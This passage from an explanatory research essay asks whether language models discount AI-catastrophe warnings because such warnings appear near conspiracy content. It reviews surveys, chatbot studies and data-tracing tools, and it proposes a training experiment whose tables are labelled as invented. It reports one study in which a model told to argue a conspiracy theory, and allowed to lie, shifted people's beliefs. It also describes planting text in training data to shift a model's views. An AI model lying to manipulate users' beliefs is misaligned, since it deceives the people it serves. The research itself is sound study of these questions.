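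The two results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In the earlier survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. A separate category for worries about alignment and control contained another 4%. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk has spread from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into the mainstream.

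AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both figures are defensible, because the team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey but only 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. Both are well below the 15% that Grace and colleagues achieved.

Familiarity with safety research may explain some of the disagreement among researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with safety concepts. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. It is unclear whether reading about safety makes people concerned or concern leads them to read about it. The sample was also small,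 and most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship program. Still, language models have presumably trained on much of this literature, which may be one reason for their higher median estimate.

The benchmark also dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures are not directly comparable with the models' answers, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and AI could disempower people without killing them.

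The choice of group matters even more than the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly changed version of the 2023 question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, so they do not represent anyone else, but the models' estimates would look low compared with theirs.

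Some researchers discount other people's warnings. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to what extent concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of those who answered said to a large extent or almost entirely. A model that learned from these researchers' writing could pick up the same skepticism from a credible source.

### How models answer conspiracy questionnaires

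If models treated AI catastrophe as a conspiracy theory, their estimates of its probability would also depend on how they treat conspiracy theories in general. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) examined that general treatment using 126 statements from psychological questionnaires on conspiracy belief. The study tested four medium-sized open-weight models: Qwen3, Mistral Small, Gemma 3 and a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards. Each model rated its agreement with the statements from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

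The models tended to reject statements about UFOs, which averaged 2.2. They agreed moderately that nothing happens by coincidence (3.4) and that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8). The last score does not necessarily show conspiracy belief, because one statement in that group is that the public never hears about many very important things, which a person could believe without suspecting a plot. People in an earlier study agreed with that statement slightly more than the models did, averaging 4.1 against 3.9.

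The models looked more conspiratorial on another statement, that apparently unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. They averaged 3.8, while people averaged 2.9. Corso and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject specific, explicit theories, but that a general conspiratorial outlook is harder to target. The team describes its general method as asking a model to predict how a person would respond, so a simpler possible explanation is that some of the scores reflect what models expect of people who take such surveys.

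The scores also changed easily. When the team put a list of conspiratorial statements into the prompt as the model's beliefs, average agreement on every conspiracy theme rose above 4.5, while answers to unrelated questions barely changed. This fits the persona hypothesis. It is unclear whether the answer to Kauk's question would be higher or lower if the user wrote like a conspiracy believer, since the answer could reflect the user's alarm or show more skepticism toward claims that sound alarmist.

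These findings make it somewhat less likely that models broadly distrust AI warnings because those warnings appear alongside conspiracy content. A model would do so only if it treated conspiratorial ideas as a reason for distrust. The four models did this for UFOs but not for broader claims about secrecy. However, all four are much smaller than today's leading systems, which may respond differently.

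### How chatbots handle conspiracy questions

Chatbots usually push back when a user asks about a well-known conspiracy theory. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbots in late 2024, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They posed as a casually curious user and asked 5 to 15 questions about each of nine theories, none of which concerned AI. The theories included the claims that aircraft spray harmful chemicals and that the September 11 attacks were an inside job.

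Most answers described the theory and corrected it with facts. The chatbots corrected it 78% of the time when the question assumed the theory was true, compared with 73% for neutral questions. But the chatbots differed a lot. Perplexity was the most consistent at correcting false claims and pointing to reliable sources. Gemini often refused to discuss political subjects, and Grok's "fun mode" joked about the theories and directed users to websites that promote them.

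The chatbots' answers also varied greatly by subject. They showed the most disapproval toward racist theories, such as the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. On the assassination of John F. Kennedy, they were mostly noncommittal and presented several explanations side by side. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers seem to design safeguards selectively, with particular attention to racism and national traumas. They attribute the Kennedy answers partly to the questions about his death that remain open.

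The Kennedy case may be the closest to AI catastrophe, because it also combines uncertainty with a large amount of conspiratorial writing. If anything, that writing led chatbots to give alternatives to the official account more prominence, rather than to reject them all. Similarly, fringe writing about AI might make a model more willing to discuss hidden plots without making it doubt the sober warnings. The analogy is loose, and these chatbots are now two years old.

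Instructions can override what a chatbot would say by default. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. On average, the model substantially shifted participants' belief in the direction it was told to argue. A chatbot's arguments about AI risk could likewise reflect the deploying company's instructions, which users usually can't see.

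No one appears to have tested whether language models classify AI risk as a conspiracy theory. Models have much of the ability this requires, since *ConspirED* (2025) found that they can identify typical traits of conspiratorial thinking in a text. A researcher could ask a model to classify pairs of claims about AI escaping human control that differ only in whether a secret group is behind the escape. This would test whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of claim, which the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale does not clearly separate.

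*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a set of yes-or-no questions about whether AI is an existential threat in research on changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. The instructions tell the model to answer as someone who does or does not believe in the danger, so the answers measure how well it can play each part. Researchers could ask models the same questions without those instructions and compare the answers with Kauk's probabilities. If a model gave a probability of 10% but answered that AI is not a threat, its answers would be inconsistent, and the probability would be a poor measure of any discount.

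## Tracing a model's stated view back to its training data

Suppose a researcher compared ten models and found that those trained on more fringe writing about AI gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The fringe writing might have caused the lower estimates, but the models would probably differ in other ways that could also explain them. A corpus with more fringe text might come from a later crawl, so its articles would discuss different events. It might have passed through a quality filter that favors blogs over research papers. The company that chose the filter might also train its assistants to sound reassuring.

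Researchers who study political opinion in language models have made more progress on the same problem. They have measured how closely models' opinions match those in their training data, and have begun to test by experiment whether the data causes the opinions.

### Political opinion as a precedent

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the opinions three open models express with the opinions in their training data. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia because these models have almost no training data in common. Olmo 3 was pretrained on the Dolma 3 corpus and midtrained on Dolmino 3, Falcon2 was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia was trained on the Pile.

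The team randomly sampled about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3 and between 174,000 and 195,000 from each of the other three corpora. Two language models labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. In Dolma 3, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 1.7 to 1 in Dolmino 3, 2.6 to 1 in the Pile and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for Olmo 3's post-training.

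A general left or right label is too vague to compare with a model's answers, so the team also had a language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as limits on migration. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the corpus's score for that policy is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support). In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59.

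To get matching scores for the models, the team asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from online questionnaires that help European voters choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Models often change their answers when the wording changes, so the team used six versions of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and repeated every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

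The table shows how closely each model's scores on the eight policies followed those of its training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3, after training on example answers | The example answers | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, after training on better and worse answers | The pairs of answers | 0.93 |
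| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The average was 0.88. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers.

These correlations are high, but each rests on only eight policies, and the corpora also resemble one another. The average correlation between two pretraining corpora was 0.96, so a model's opinions will match almost any of them. Falcon2 shows how little a match proves. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb (0.88) and $r_{23}$ is the correlation between RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 (0.956), then the correlation between Falcon2 and Dolma 3 must satisfy

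$$r_{13} \ge r_{12}\,r_{23} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)} \approx 0.70.$$

Falcon2's opinions therefore correlate at 0.70 or more with a corpus it did not train on.

The results also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because both kinds of data lean the same way. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, which suggests that pretraining matters, but base models gave weak and inconsistent answers. Earlier findings are mixed. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how models respond to arguments, cites one experiment in which pretraining on politically biased text shifted a model's opinions, and another study in which base models were fairly neutral and leaned left only after further training.

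Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations are "associative rather than causal" and do not show that changing the data would change the models' opinions. The same method would be even weaker for AI catastrophe because it is a single issue, and a researcher would need scores for several related claims, or for many models, to calculate a correlation at all.

### Changing the text to test for cause

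In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched text before changing it. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for passages that overlapped with news the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

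Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. If conspiracy stories about AI spread the same way, a count based on lists of fringe domains would miss most copies.

The team then took Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and gave it extra pretraining on one of three sets of documents: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years and of similar length, or a sample of ordinary Chinese web text. Every version then had the same post-training, so differences in topic, date or post-training could not easily explain the results.

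After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favorable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said it was a democracy.

The scripted articles moved the model toward their claims, as the planted falsehoods did in earlier experiments. This is only weak evidence against a credibility discount, because the articles had appeared in ordinary newspapers and did not look unreliable. The model was also trained on them last, which probably strengthened their effect, and the team does not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

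### Tools that search the training data

Several tools let researchers look for the text behind a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Allen Institute for AI runs for its Olmo models. The tool finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the longest and most unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. For the largest Olmo 2 model, it searched 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds. The institute has since extended it to Olmo 3.

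Researchers can also search for phrases of their own. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public search engine for 45.6 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three Common Crawl crawls from early 2025. The engine counts a short phrase in under half a second and can retrieve the documents that contain it. Searching for the exact wording of the 2023 survey question that Kauk put to 241 models would show how often the question appears on the web, whether the surveyed researchers' 5% appears with it, and how many of the pages belong to fringe sites.

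A text match between an answer and a training document does not show that the document influenced the answer. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The biography wrongly had him working at Anthropic, and OlmoTrace returned documents that had nothing to do with him. One matched only on the words "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the". An answer about AI risk is full of stock phrases like this, so the tool could easily return a conspiracy site that had no effect on the answer.

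In its announcement of Olmo 3, which Willison quotes, the institute says the tool lets users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Liu and colleagues are rightly more careful, warning that users should not interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. In their own test, only 55% of the documents ranked in the top five were relevant to the conversation.

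The lack of a match in the training data also does not rule out influence. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models can complete passages word for word that are not in their training data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a model of about a billion parameters, which completed 74.4% of the test passages. Fringe text could also change a model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe without the model repeating any of the text's wording.

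Other methods try to estimate influence directly. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) calculated how training on each passage would change a model's parameters, and compared this with the change that would make a given answer more likely. They checked the estimates by training the finished model for one more step on a passage and measuring how much the answer's probability rose. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact, but the new method was better at finding passages that raised the answer's probability. Many of these influential passages only mentioned similar names or the same kind of relationship. In larger models, the influential passages overlapped more with those that stated the fact.

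By August 2026, independent researchers could combine such estimates with a causal test. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated the influence of 5.68 million Dolma 3 documents on Olmo 3's answers to four standard tests. Literature was the category most closely tied to social reasoning. Matlin and Chakraborty then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its social reasoning score fell more than when it unlearned randomly chosen literary documents.

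A researcher could do the same with fringe documents about AI, then ask the model for the probability of catastrophe again. This would take much less compute than training a new model. But a random sample would contain too few of these documents, so the researcher would have to search for them. In the invented corpus used earlier to illustrate lift, 0.006% of documents are fringe texts about AI catastrophe, so a sample of 5.68 million would include only about 340.

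### An experiment for AI risk

A more direct test would place identical warnings of AI catastrophe alongside articles from different kinds of sites. A researcher would write several thousand short warnings and collect two sets of articles that do not mention AI, one from conspiracy sites and one from mainstream sites. The sets should be similar in length, date and fluency.

The researcher builds three corpora, each containing both the conspiracy articles and the mainstream articles. The researcher inserts the warnings into the conspiracy articles in the first corpus, inserts the same warnings into the mainstream articles in the second, and omits them from the third. The first two corpora therefore contain the same words and differ only in which words appear together. Each corpus has one version with the site's name and address at the top of every article and one without, so the researcher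 trains six models and gives them all the same post-training.

The corpora with AI warnings also contain warnings about an invented hazard, such as a fungus that could destroy the world's grain, in separate articles of the same kind. Because the web contains nothing about the fungus, researchers can use it to test how conspiracy material affects a model's judgment of a claim not previously associated with conspiracy theories. Several invented hazards would be better than one, in case the models find a particular one implausible.

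Bordt and Pawelczyk's work could make part of this affordable. They ran ten experiments during a single pretraining run, changing only 1.8% of the training data in total, and found that the experiments hardly affected one another. They have also released software for doing this with Olmo 3. Researchers could not use one model to compare both placements of the AI warnings, since all the warnings would affect the same answer. They could, however, test dozens of invented hazards in one model, placing warnings about half of them among conspiracy articles and warnings about the rest among mainstream ones. This would show whether models discount claims from conspiracy articles in general. Spreading the warnings evenly through training would avoid the extra influence of text that appears late.

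The researcher would take three measurements, before and after post-training:

- **Stated probability.** The model answers Kauk's question, without the list of causes and in several wordings.
- **Seriousness.** The model rates the danger from 1 to 7 and divides a budget between it and other dangers, such as pandemics.
- **Classification.** The model says whether the claim is a conspiracy theory or a scientific concern.

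The researcher can give the base models a few sample questions and answers, then compare the probabilities they assign to each possible reply. The researcher can also ask each model what the warnings said, to check how much it learned from them. If a model learned less from the conspiracy articles, for instance because they were harder to predict, that might explain its lower estimate, rather than the articles' credibility.

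### A worked comparison

Suppose the experiment produced these invented results:

| Danger | Among mainstream articles | Among conspiracy articles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Invented hazard | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |

The effect specific to AI risk is the difference between the two falls:

$$(10 - 7) - (5 - 4.5) = 2.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The 0.5 points estimate how much conspiracy neighbors lower the model's belief in a danger it has not read about elsewhere. The other 2.5 points need an explanation specific to AI, such as existing links on the web between AI and conspiracy theories. The 0.5 points are still part of the effect on the model's estimate of AI risk. If conspiracy neighbors lowered belief in every danger equally, fringe text would still lower that estimate, even though the effect specific to AI would be zero.

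The result of the subtraction also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or proportions. If both estimates fell by 30%, AI risk would go from 10% to 7% and the invented hazard from 5% to 3.5%. Subtracting would then give an AI-specific effect of 1.5 points, even though the proportional drop was the same. The researcher should therefore choose the measure in advance, and preferably use invented hazards for which models' probability estimates are close to those for AI catastrophe.

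The estimate of 2.5 points could also reflect random variation between training runs. Suppose each of the four percentages would vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point, if the researcher retrained the same model. With one run per corpus, the estimate would have a standard error of 2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Four runs per corpus would reduce the standard error to 1 point.

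Even a reliable difference of 2.5 points would not establish a credibility discount by itself. The researcher also needs the models trained without warnings, as in the earlier three-model comparison. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how to interpret different results for AI catastrophe.

| No warnings | Mainstream articles | Conspiracy articles | Outcome it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
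| 9% | 10% | 7% | A credibility discount |
| 6% | 10% | 7% | Fringe warnings raise belief, but less than mainstream ones |
| 6% | 10% | 10% | Repetition raises belief, whatever the source |
| 6% | 10% | 6% | The model ignores fringe warnings, or repetition and distrust cancel out |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The added warnings have no effect |

If the researcher got the result in the fourth row, they could double the number of warnings in the conspiracy articles. A model that ignored the warnings would still answer 6%. If the effects of repetition and distrust had been canceling each other out, the answer would probably change, since the two are unlikely to grow at exactly the same rate.

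Comparing the versions with and without site names would help explain any discount. If the discount appeared only when the names were visible, the model would be responding to the sites' reputations. If it was just as large without them, the content or style of the surrounding article would be enough to cause it, and removing web addresses from training data would not prevent it.

The other measurements could reveal effects that don't show up in the probability. A model might classify AI catastrophe as a conspiracy theory more often but still give it a 10% chance. That would suggest it had learned to associate the claim with the people who make it, but not to treat it as false. If the models differed before post-training but not afterward, fringe text would have affected the base model but not the answers users see.

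A finding of no effect would apply only to sober warnings, because the experiment inserts the same ones everywhere. Real conspiracy sites usually tell stories about AI that involve plotters and secret plans, and those might affect a model in ways that a sober paragraph inserted into an article about vaccines does not. The researcher could test this with one more corpus that replaces the inserted warnings with the same number of real conspiracy posts about AI.
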